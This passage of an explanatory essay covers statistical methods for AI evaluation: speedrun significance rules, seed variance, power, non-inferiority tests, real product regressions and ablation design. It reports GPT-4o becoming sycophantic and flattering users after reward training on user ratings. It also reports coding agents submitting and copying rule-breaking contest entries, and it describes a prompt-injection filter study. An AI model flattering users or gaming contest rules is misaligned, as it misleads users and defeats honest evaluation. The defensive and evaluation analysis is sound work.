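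A laxer rule would accept changes that do nothing. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, consider a contest that runs the candidate and the current best once each and accepts the candidate if it comes out ahead. With symmetrical noise, a change with no effect passes half the time. In their own training runs, a change that only renamed a variable passed 8 times out of 20. They also point out that the speedrun's stricter rule is weakened by letting contestants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post.

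### One submission, several null hypotheses

In a May 2026 post, djdumpling describes a speedrun record set with two classmates at Yale. They changed the model's attention layers, which combine information from earlier words, by removing the part of each layer's output that repeats the current word. A learnable number, called the gate, controls how much is removed.

The team first tried each of a couple of dozen ideas in a single run, which was enough to reject about a third of them. A narrower network, for example, missed the target by 0.04 nats, nearly 30 times the standard deviation between runs. Most of the remaining ideas got eight runs. With eight runs in each group, the standard error of a difference is about 0.0007 nats, so the team could hope to detect effects of roughly 0.0014 nats or more.

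A lower loss earns nothing by itself in this contest, so the team spent it on shorter training, cutting the schedule from 1,440 steps to 1,410. They also ran a control with the shorter schedule and no gate. Each version had ten runs:

| Version | Steps | Time (seconds) | Loss (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 ± 0.00145 |
| Control, no gate | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 ± 0.00093 |
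| With gate | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 ± 0.00105 |

The post gives a p-value of about 0.0014 for the improvement in loss over the old record and labels it a Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. The published means and deviations do not produce that value. They do produce it for a different null hypothesis:

| Null hypothesis | Difference (nats) | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
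| The gated version's mean loss is 3.28 or higher | 0.00135 | 4.1 | 0.0014 (one-sided) |
| The gated version and the old record have equal mean loss | 0.00076 | 1.3 | 0.20 (two-sided) |
| The gate makes no difference at 1,410 steps | 0.00451 | 10.2 | below 0.0000001 (two-sided) |
| The old record's mean loss is 3.28 or higher | 0.00059 | 1.3 | 0.12 (one-sided) |

The first row is the test in the contest's rules, which the submission passes. The second row is the comparison named in the post. It gives only weak evidence that the submission's loss is lower than the old record's, since the 95% interval runs from 0.0004 higher to 0.0020 lower. This doesn't count against the submission, which only had to match the target in less time. It did so by 0.55 seconds, which is more than seven standard errors.

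The control in the third row is the evidence that the gate works. It cut the same 30 steps without the gate and missed the target by 0.003 nats, so the steps were needed and the gate made up for their loss. The gate also took 1.1 of the 1.6 seconds that the shorter schedule saved.

The last row shows that a result can fail the test even when its mean is below 3.28. On the team's machine, the old record would not have qualified on ten runs. Its mean was so close to 3.28 that reaching p < 0.01 would have taken about 36 runs with the same mean and standard deviation. The gated version did qualify again on a second machine, where 11 runs averaged 3.27890, with a p-value of about 0.006.

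### Parameter Golf

A contest can also demand a gain of a certain size. In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, in which entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a model that fitted, with its code, into 16 megabytes. According to the contest rules hosted by Mintlify, a new record had to improve on the old one by at least 0.005 nats, and the logs had to show at p < 0.01 that the entry had achieved *that* improvement. The null hypothesis is therefore that the true gain is smaller than 0.005, and the test statistic is

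t = (d − 0.005) / SE,

where d is the observed gain and SE its standard error. With noise like the speedrun's and ten runs on each side, an entry would need an observed gain of about 0.0066 nats. A true gain of 0.0045, the attention gate's estimated effect at 1,410 steps, could not honestly qualify after any number of runs, even though it is overwhelmingly significant against zero.

OpenAI waived the statistical requirement for changes that only made the code run faster, which is reasonable as long as the faster code computes the same thing. The rules also discouraged trying many seeds to find a lucky one, and doing so could lead to disqualification.

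*Predicted val_bpb ~1.054 on PR #2014 base*, by anderamondarainh-stack, also involved the attention gate. The entrant could not afford a complete run and submitted a forecast, citing "p=0.0014" as a reason to expect the gate to help. But that p-value came from comparing another recipe's result with 3.28, and doesn't measure the size of the gain in a new system. Training can also move a gate whose strength starts at zero to a harmful setting, although the entrant reasoned that such a gate can't make things worse. When briantkolb added a different learnable gate, also starting from zero, to a speedrun recipe, the loss over five seeds averaged 0.030 nats higher than without it.

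OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks. The vast majority of submitters mentioned using coding agents. Many entries were small edits of the current leaders. Some entries broke the rules and scored unusually well, and other agents copied them and built on the same invalid approach. Hundreds of submissions sometimes arrived in a day, too many for people to read, so OpenAI built a bot to flag entries for human review. The organisers independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard.

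Repeated runs do not protect against invalid entries. If a bug in the scoring lowers the loss, it will do so with every seed and the p-value will be low, so somebody has to read the code to catch it. The rules addressed one such risk by requiring anyone who changed the tokenization to prove that their score was correct.

Agents also make repeated runs routine. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. One reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. With that many attempts, some seeds will do well by luck, so the contest requires results to clear a noise threshold.

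### Repeated seeds in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem years earlier. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' averages looked like results from different algorithms. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues argued that researchers who can do only a few runs should report intervals instead of single averages.

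Reinforcement learning later became a standard way to train language models to reason, and small mathematics tests became a standard way to score them. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) scored nine such models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls how answers are sampled. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points and were largest on the two smallest tests, which had 30 and 40 problems. On a 30-problem test, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Moving the same model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8%.

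They then rescored published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds on the small tests and three on the larger ones. Several gains shrank or disappeared. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15% on some tests over the DeepSeek model they started from. In the rerun, the DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, with no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, built on the same DeepSeek model, still showed an improvement, scoring 37.0%. On AIME 2025 it scored 30.3%, compared with 22.3% for the DeepSeek model. Models trained on worked examples of reasoning improved more consistently. One of them, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for its starting model.

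The seeds in this study are evaluation seeds. Using ten of them gave a precise enough score for one trained model to show that the claims about Open-RS were overstated. They cannot establish that DeepScaleR's recipe would work a second time, because DeepScaleR was trained only once. Papers often write "ten seeds" for both repeated evaluation and repeated training, so readers have to check which one was done.

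Results also vary between runs of an agent, even when no model is being trained. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how well agents speed up existing programs. Judging the same submissions again changed the total score by about 1.5 points, because timings varied and a few programs passed once and failed the next time. Scores varied more between fresh runs of an agent, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points. *Accelerate Bench* attributes about a third of the variance between runs to judging and the rest to the agent's search, but this estimate is very imprecise because it is based on three runs. The unit of replication for a claim about the agent is a fresh attempt at the tasks, while a claim about how well an agent does research or improves itself requires repeating the whole effort from the beginning. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models,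 but ranks each model by its best validated result, which may be far from its typical result.

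## Showing that a change does no harm

Developers make many changes that they don't expect to raise the score, such as switching to a cheaper model, compressing the one they have or asking it for shorter answers. To check that quality has not dropped, they usually score both versions and ship the change if they find no statistically significant regression.

A test may find no significant harm because the change is harmless or because the test was too small to detect the harm. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers misreport a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

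A finding of no meaningful effect may not hold when more models are tested. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects models that grade other models' answers, tested three graders and reported no meaningful effect on factuality tasks. With 24 graders, the pooled effect was nearly three times the threshold for a meaningful one.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

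*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. A developer can work out both before running the test.

Let δ be the true drop and SE the standard error of the paired difference. At the 5% level, a two-sided test counts a drop as significant when the observed drop is larger than 1.96 SE. Observed drops scatter around δ in a bell curve, and 80% of them are larger than δ − 0.84 SE. The test has 80% power when those two points coincide:

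δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so δ = 2.80 SE.

For right-or-wrong scores, let p be the disagreement rate, the share of questions on which exactly one system succeeds. Each disagreement adds a squared difference of 1, so for two systems of similar quality Var(d) is about p, and SE is √(p / n). Substituting this and solving for n gives the number of questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / δ² = 7.85 × p / δ².

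In the 500-question example with 30 wins against 15, the systems disagreed on 45 questions, or 9%. This gives a standard error of 1.34 points and a minimum detectable effect of 3.8 points. Detecting a drop of 1 point with the same power takes about 7,000 questions. A one-sided test, which suits a developer who is only looking for harm, lowers the minimum detectable effect to 3.3 points and the number of questions needed to detect a 1-point drop to about 5,600.

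Miller gives a more general formula that covers partial credit and repeated answers, and uses the variance of the paired difference in place of p. In one of his examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points when each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points when each answers ten times.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tested compressed versions of language models on up to 25,282 questions. One version, which stored some intermediate results as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, scored 0.79 points below the original, with a p-value of about 0.00002. It disagreed with the original on 9% of questions, so a 500-question test would have had only about a 9% chance of detecting a drop of that size. Disagreement alone doesn't show harm, because another compressed version disagreed with the original on 8.7% of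 questions without losing any accuracy, and rerunning the original changed the marks on 1.3%.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to do a power calculation before commissioning an evaluation, using a small pilot to estimate the variance. Basedash, whose agent answers questions about business data, had been running its own benchmark for about a year before it did this calculation. A new model was 70% cheaper and scored about 7 points lower, but the benchmark's minimum detectable effect was roughly 10 points, so it couldn't reliably detect a drop of that size. Most of the changes the company shipped were smaller still, worth 1 to 3 points.

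Basedash then switched to paired comparisons and found a drop of 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 14.6, so it kept the old model. The result was barely significant. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the minimum detectable effect was still about 10 points. Such a test would miss a true drop of 7.3 points about half the time.

### The non-inferiority test

To show that a loss is small, a developer has to reverse the burden of proof. The null hypothesis of a *non-inferiority test* is that the candidate is worse than the baseline by at least a stated margin, M. Rejecting it is evidence that any loss is smaller than M. If d̄ is the candidate's average score minus the baseline's, the test statistic is

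z = (d̄ + M) / SE.

Drug regulators usually require z to exceed 1.96, which happens exactly when the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above −M.

Suppose a candidate scores 0.5 points below the baseline, with a standard error of 1.34 points. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.71, so the drop is not significant. But testing whether the loss is under a margin of 2 points gives z = 1.5 / 1.34 = 1.12 and a one-sided p-value of 0.13. The 95% interval runs from −3.1 to +2.1 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of 3 points, and the developer can't claim that the loss is under 2.

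The two tests can come out in any combination:

| 95% interval for the change (points) | Significant regression? | Evidence that any loss is under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −3.1 to +2.1 | No | No |
| −1.2 to +0.8 | No | Yes |
| −1.2 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −4.5 to −0.9 | Yes | No |

The third row is the 8-bit model from Kübler and colleagues, which is measurably worse than the original but by less than 2 points. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), includes the same combination among its example outcomes. The name "non-inferior" is therefore misleading, since it can apply to a candidate that is measurably worse than the original.

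A harmless change can fail the test if the evaluation set is small. With 500 questions, 9% disagreement and a 2-point margin, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline would pass only about a third of the time. The same formula, with M in place of δ, shows that the developer needs about 1,800 questions for an 80% chance of passing. If the candidate is actually half a point worse, it is only 1.5 points from the margin, and the number of questions needed rises to 3,100.

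An *equivalence test* adds a second limit, to show that a change has made a score neither much lower nor much higher. *LLM Judges as Raters* used one to check whether five updates to essay-grading models had left their agreement with human graders the same, and none of the updates passed. For four of them, the interval for the change in agreement excluded zero, so agreement had changed. The fifth was inconclusive because the test found neither a significant change nor evidence of equivalence.

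Careless measurement makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If a grader marked half the answers by tossing a coin, a true drop of 4 points would be measured as 2 on average. The same carelessness would make a real improvement harder to show. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Medicines Agency, calls the ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity". The best way to check for it in a trial is to add a placebo group, but that often means withholding an effective treatment from patients. AI developers can avoid this problem by scoring a deliberately weakened version of the system to see whether the evaluation detects the damage.

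### Who should choose the margin

The margin is a judgement about how much loss is acceptable, and it can't be calculated from a formula. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), which covers replacing a predictive model with a cheaper or simpler one, recommends basing the margin on knowledge of the field. The EMA draft suggests consulting clinical experts or patient representatives. For an AI product, the equivalent would be the people who are affected by the loss or accountable for it, such as users and support staff. They should choose the margin before anyone sees the scores, and the engineer who wants to ship the change shouldn't choose it alone.

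EMA rejects setting the margin at whatever the available data can rule out, and advises researchers whose trial cannot be large enough to admit that they can't show what they set out to show. Likewise, a developer whose 500 questions can rule out only a loss of 4 points or more can't show that a change does no harm, unless a 4-point loss is acceptable.

Basedash later adopted a different model, 22% cheaper than its default, after a comparison found "no reliable change" and better process scores. Under the company's rule, that verdict covers any interval that includes zero, so it could apply to a loss of 1 point or 8 points. The verdict therefore doesn't show that the switch was sensible, though it may well have been. Comparing the same interval with a margin would have shown whether the data ruled out an unacceptable loss.

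A margin also needs a fixed baseline. If each version is compared only with the previous one and may be almost 2 points worse, ten changes that each look harmless could make the system nearly 20 points worse.

A change can raise the average score, or lower it only slightly, and still cause large losses for some users. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. In the 500-question example, the candidate got 15 of the baseline's 300 correctly answered questions wrong, a negative flip rate of 5%. Losses can also fall on one category of task. In *TAME* (2026), 66 of 100 proposed edits raised the average score while noticeably lowering the score in some category, on a suite chosen for conflict between categories. An especially important kind of task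 needs its own margin and enough questions to test it.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Some failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, matter even if they hardly affect the average. Suppose a candidate completes 300 test tasks without deleting any files it shouldn't. If its true failure rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when r is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. At a 1% failure rate, an agent that handled 50,000 tasks a day would delete customers' files 500 times daily.

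The upper limit after n clean trials is about 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. The trials also have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of one request don't count as 300 trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, for which 299 prompts are enough. It hardly distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because a model would have a clean result 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one. About 4,600 prompts would be needed to make a clean result ten times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

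Detecting a rise in a rare failure takes even more data. If a change doubles the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the two versions fail on different prompts, the disagreement rate is 0.3% and the sample-size formula gives about 23,500 prompts.

Kaur instead proposes trying to provoke the failure. If a tester could do so in 90% of attempts on an unsafe model and 10% on a safe one, a single unsuccessful attempt would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts for distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. These figures are invented, and few testers can know their success rates so well, but the example shows why a developer with a particular harm in mind should look for it directly.

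### Claude Code in spring 2026

More questions are no help if none of them exercises what the change broke. In April 2026 Anthropic published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an account of why users of its coding agent had been complaining for weeks. Three changes were responsible:

| Change | Dates in use | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
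| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the removal on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful |
| Length limit in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The evaluations of the first change correctly showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but users disagreed, so the mistake was in the margin, meaning how much loss of intelligence Anthropic considered acceptable.

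The second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so an evaluation that used only fresh sessions could not detect it, however many tasks it included. Even a representative sample would dilute the effect. If one session in twenty were affected and lost 20 points, the average would fall by 1 point, which takes about 7,000 questions to detect at 9% disagreement. Two unrelated experiments also masked the bug when staff tried to reproduce it, and confirming the cause took more than a week.

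The length limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no regression in weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, a form of ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

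The post gives no sample size or interval for that 3%, and a search across many prompt lines and evaluations will find some drops by chance. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both were tested on the same tasks. Anthropic reverted the line immediately, which was reasonable even on fairly weak evidence because a mistaken revert would only have led to some extra text.

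The timing made each problem harder to recognise. The first two changes overlapped for 12 days and affected different sets of sessions. After Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on 7 April, users returning to idle sessions still had a forgetful agent for three more days, so complaints could continue after a correct fix. Anthropic introduced the length limit six days after the second fix, on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the new prompt and the new model. From outside, the three problems looked like one broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

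Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and continues to test the prompt line by line. It promised that more staff would use the exact public version of the product. It will also test changes that might reduce intelligence over a longer trial period and release them gradually.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed, including offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed datasets before release, and an *A/B test*.

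An A/B test gives the candidate to a random group of users while others keep the baseline, then compares how the groups respond. Running both versions at the same time removes confounds such as a busy week or a change in the news. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Because the two groups contain different people, the developer cannot pair their ratings, and the number of users needed in each group is

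n = 2 × 7.85 × q(1 − q) / δ²,

where q is the approval rate and each user gives one rating. Detecting a 1-point fall from 60% takes about 38,000 users per group. That would be a lot for a small company. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a test on one user in a thousand would have reached half a million people.

The A/B test measured whether users liked the update, and they seemed to, but people often like agreement. A larger test would have made the favourable result more certain without measuring sycophancy. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured whether training had achieved its target. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy either.

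Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI chose to release the update despite these impressions because users had responded positively. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Separate tests cannot detect harm that arises only from a combination, so the final version needs its own no-harm test.

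OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to block releases over problems of personality, reliability or deception, even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to offer users an optional early-testing phase, give hands-on testing more weight, and list known limitations in release notes. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often the testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out well, which we would need to know to judge how much weight their unease deserved.

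### The cost of a broader suite

Both companies promised broader evaluations, which will catch more harm but also raise more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent evaluations on a harmless change and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Half of those results would be apparent gains, but testing each evaluation only for harm, at the 2.5% level, would still leave a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

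Dividing the significance level by 20 controls the false alarms but makes small drops harder to detect. With 500 questions per evaluation and 9% disagreement, the minimum detectable effect rises from 3.8 to 5.2 points. Keeping it at 3.8 takes almost twice as many questions. A developer can instead rerun only the evaluations that raised an alarm, using fresh questions. This removes most false alarms with little extra testing, but a real drop must then be detected twice. If each test has 80% power, the chance of detecting it both times is 64%.

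Requiring a change to pass a non-inferiority test on every evaluation can block harmless changes. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it will pass all of them about 1% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test needs a pass rate of nearly 99% and about 2.3 times as many questions. A developer who can't run that many questions might reserve strict margins for the few measures that matter most and investigate apparent drops on the others.

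An alarm can be ambiguous even with plenty of data. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of three ways of combining its benchmark results gives a p-value below 0.05, which could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. One compressed model lost only 0.11 points overall, with a p-value of 0.21, but the two methods more sensitive to damage on a single benchmark gave p-values of about 0.01. The model may have lost some ability in one area, or the low p-values may be due to chance.

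Checking for harm can take fewer questions and less grading. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro and removed the questions on which its score never changed. This cut the set almost in half and kept 86% of the disagreements with one compressed version of the model and 89% with another. When people do the grading, *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that they can skip every prompt on which the old and new versions give the same final answer, since the difference there is zero.

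Questions that a system always answers correctly are still useful, because a failure on one may be the first sign of a serious fault. Basedash kept five such tasks as alarms, and any failure on them overrides the main verdict. That rule is strict for a system with random output. If the unchanged agent failed each task once in a hundred attempts, three attempts at each of the five would set off a false alarm in 14% of runs. Repeating the failed task a few dozen times would usually show whether the alarm was false, and takes far less work than another full evaluation.

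## Ablation as a causal claim

Developers often change several parts of a system at once. One release of an agent might add a planning step, a search tool and a longer prompt. If the new version passes its tests for benefit and for harm, the developer knows that the bundle helped, but not which part was responsible. Developers usually find out by ablating the parts one at a time.

Let N be the set of new parts and v(S) the true performance of the system with only the parts in S. Removing part i from the full system estimates

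v(N) − v(N∖{i}),

where N∖{i} means every part except i. In Holland's terms this is the causal effect of part i, relative to a system that lacks it. Its size depends on the other parts and on the tasks. "The planner adds four points" is therefore short for a longer claim: in this agent, with this search tool and this prompt, on tasks like these, having the planner raises the score by four points. A stronger underlying model might plan well enough unaided for the same planner to add nothing.

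Each removal is a comparison like any other, so Krishnamachari advises using the same seeds, conditions and intervals as in the main result and correcting for the number of parts tested.

### From brain lesions to software

Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a region of the brain and, if behaviour suffers, infer that the region plays a part in it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats switching off part of a neural network as the same kind of intervention. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the wide use of ablation on the nervous systems of fruit flies, vertebrates and humans, then applies it to two image-recognition networks.

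Ablation can correctly identify which components a system needs for a task without showing what those components do. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of several video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but the transistors involved carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game.

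### Two parts, four versions

Suppose a developer adds parts A and B to an agent that scores 60, and the score rises to 65. The parts might overlap, like two search tools that find mostly the same documents:

| Overlapping parts | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60 | 64 |
| With A | 64 | 65 |

Or they might work only together, like a tool and the instructions for using it:

| Parts that work only together | Without B | With B |
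|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60 | 60 |
| With A | 60 | 65 |

The most common design is *leave-one-out*, which removes each part in turn from the full system and measures the drop in score. If parts A and B overlap, removing either one can lower the score by only 1 point, even though together they raised it by 5. A developer who concluded that neither mattered and deleted both would lose all 5 points. If A and B work only together, removing either one lowers the score by 5 points, so their measured effects add up to 10, twice the actual gain.

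An *add-one-in* design starts from the baseline and adds the parts one after another. The credits now add up to 5, but they depend on the order. In the overlapping system, whichever of A and B goes in first gets 4 points and the other gets 1. A chart of cumulative gains can therefore make a part look weak only because it went in last.

A *full factorial* design runs every combination, which here means all four versions. It is the only one of these designs that reveals the *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects:

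I = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

The interaction is 65 − 64 − 64 + 60 = −3 points for the overlapping parts and 65 − 60 − 60 + 60 = +5 points for the parts that work only together. A part's leave-one-out credit is its effect alone plus this interaction, so it is 4 − 3 = 1 point in the first system and 0 + 5 = 5 points in the second.

The number of versions doubles with each part, so ten parts need 1,024. Krishnamachari suggests a *fractional factorial* design when the full grid is too large to run. With three parts, a developer could run only four of the eight versions: A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. Comparing the two versions that contain A with the two that don't estimates A's effect. However, this estimate also includes any interaction between B and C, so the developer has to assume that interaction is small.

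Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's prompt one at a time, which is a leave-one-out design. This design can miss a fault that either of two lines can cause on its own, because removing one leaves the other in place.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a group's winnings among its members in 1953, and researchers now use it to divide a gain in performance among the parts of a system. The *Shapley value* of a part is its average contribution over all the orders in which a developer could add the parts. With k parts, it is

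φᵢ = (1 / k!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all k! orders and P is the set of parts that come before i in each order. With two overlapping parts, A contributes 4 points if it goes in first and 1 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. If the parts work only together, A contributes 0 or 5, and the average is again 2.5.

| Method | Overlapping parts: credit to A, B | Parts that work only together: credit to A, B |
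|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Add-one-in, A first | 4, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Add-one-in, B first | 1, 4 | 5, 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Shapley values always add up to the total gain and don't depend on an arbitrary order, which makes them a fair way to share credit. But they hide the interaction between parts, so the two systems get identical values even though deleting A lowers the score by 1 point in one and 5 in the other. No single edit to either system changes its score by 2.5 points. A developer deciding whether to delete a part needs the leave-one-out figure, and one deciding which part to build first needs the effect of each part alone.

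Calculating a part's Shapley value exactly requires every combination of parts, so when there are many parts, researchers estimate it by averaging the part's effect over a random sample of orders in which parts are removed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes Neuron Shapley, which estimates these values for a network's individual neurons by setting them to zero. A neuron still gets credit if it is useful only alongside another one.

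### Why interactions take more runs

A single difference compares two noisy scores, while an interaction combines four. If the average score of each version has variance σ² / R after R independent runs, the variance of a difference is 2σ² / R and that of an interaction is 4σ² / R. Measuring the interaction as precisely therefore takes twice as many runs of each of twice as many versions, or four times as many runs in total. If the interaction is half as large as the difference, detecting it equally reliably takes sixteen times as many runs.

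If a training method's runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% power takes about 7 runs of each version, or 14 in all. Detecting an interaction of 3 points, the size of the one between the overlapping parts, takes about 14 runs of each of four versions, or 56 in all. Few developers can pay for that many training runs, so a reported result of "no significant interaction" from a handful of seeds usually doesn't rule one out.

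Prompts and tools take less compute to test because they require no training. The developer can score all four versions on the same questions, calculate s(A, B) − s(A) − s(B) + s(neither) for each question, and apply the usual formula for a paired standard error to the results.

### Deletion and substitution

Removing a part can also change what the remaining parts receive. If a filter passes doubtful cases from one stage to the next, an experimenter who removes a stage has to decide what happens to those cases. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) measures how much that decision matters.

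BARBICAN is a filter built to protect AI agents from *prompt injection*, meaning malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. The research group that built it also ran this study, using 25,000 test prompts, half of them attacks. BARBICAN's early stages settle the clear cases and send the borderline ones, 7,453 in this test, to a small neural classifier. BARBICAN blocks prompts that the classifier labels malicious. It releases those labeled benign only if further rules allow it, and otherwise blocks them as unresolved.

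Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish *deletion*, which switches the classifier off, from *substitution*, which leaves everything in place but fixes the verdict at a constant. They also repaired a fault in the classifier and tried a stronger one in its place:

| Change to the classifier | Decisions changed, out of 25,000 |
|---|---|
| Switch it off and treat its inputs as allowed | 674 |
| Switch it off and leave its inputs unresolved | 135 |
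| Switch it off and use BARBICAN's own fallback | 12 |
| Fix its verdict at "benign" | 140 |
| Fix its verdict at "malicious" | 12 |
| Repair its fault | 55 |
| Replace it with a stronger classifier | 16 |

The effects of the three deletions differ 56-fold, though a paper could describe each deletion as "without the classifier". In the largest, the share of attacks blocked fell from 80.7% to 75.3%. Most of that drop came from removing the rule that blocks prompts while they wait for a verdict, so it is weaker evidence for the classifier than it appears.

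Fixing the verdict at "malicious" corrected 12 mistakes and caused none, while fixing it at "benign" let through 140 more attacks. The verdict affected the outcome for only these 152 prompts, all of which were attacks, so no classifier in that position, however accurate, could have done better than a constant "malicious".

This explains why improving the classifier barely helped. The original had a fault in how it split text into pieces, and it separated attacks from harmless prompts worse than chance. Fixing the fault raised its score from 0.39 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet the whole system then blocked slightly fewer attacks. The improved classifier correctly labelled 202 harmless prompts as benign, but BARBICAN's release rules still blocked all of them. The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions when used in an earlier stage, blocking more attacks and raising fewer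 false alarms.

Deletion is not always misleading. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a filter made of public classifiers, in which 48% of the borderline prompts were attacks and the release rules were looser. Deleting the final classifier changed 2,253 or 1,288 decisions, depending on the method, and replacing it with one of the two constants changed 1,288 or 721. The classifier made 519 more correct decisions than the better constant, so it was useful in this filter.

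The detailed measurements concern one filter that the researchers chose and built themselves, so the 56-fold range is an example, not a typical figure. Incomplete reporting is more widespread. The researchers examined 19 layered defences, 16 of which had credit assigned to their parts by removing or isolating them. Only one came with a full account of what happened to the inputs of a removed stage, and none was tested with a constant verdict. The researchers ask developers to report the mix of cases that reaches a stage, exactly how they switched the stage off, and the result with each constant verdict.

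Deleting a stage is the right experiment for deciding whether to remove it from a product, provided the test handles the cases the stage would have handled as the product would without it. Replacing the stage with a substitute tests whether its judgements help the system. Krishnamachari considers replacing a part with a simpler counterpart the most rigorous kind of ablation, where a natural counterpart exists.

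### Retraining without a part, or switching it off

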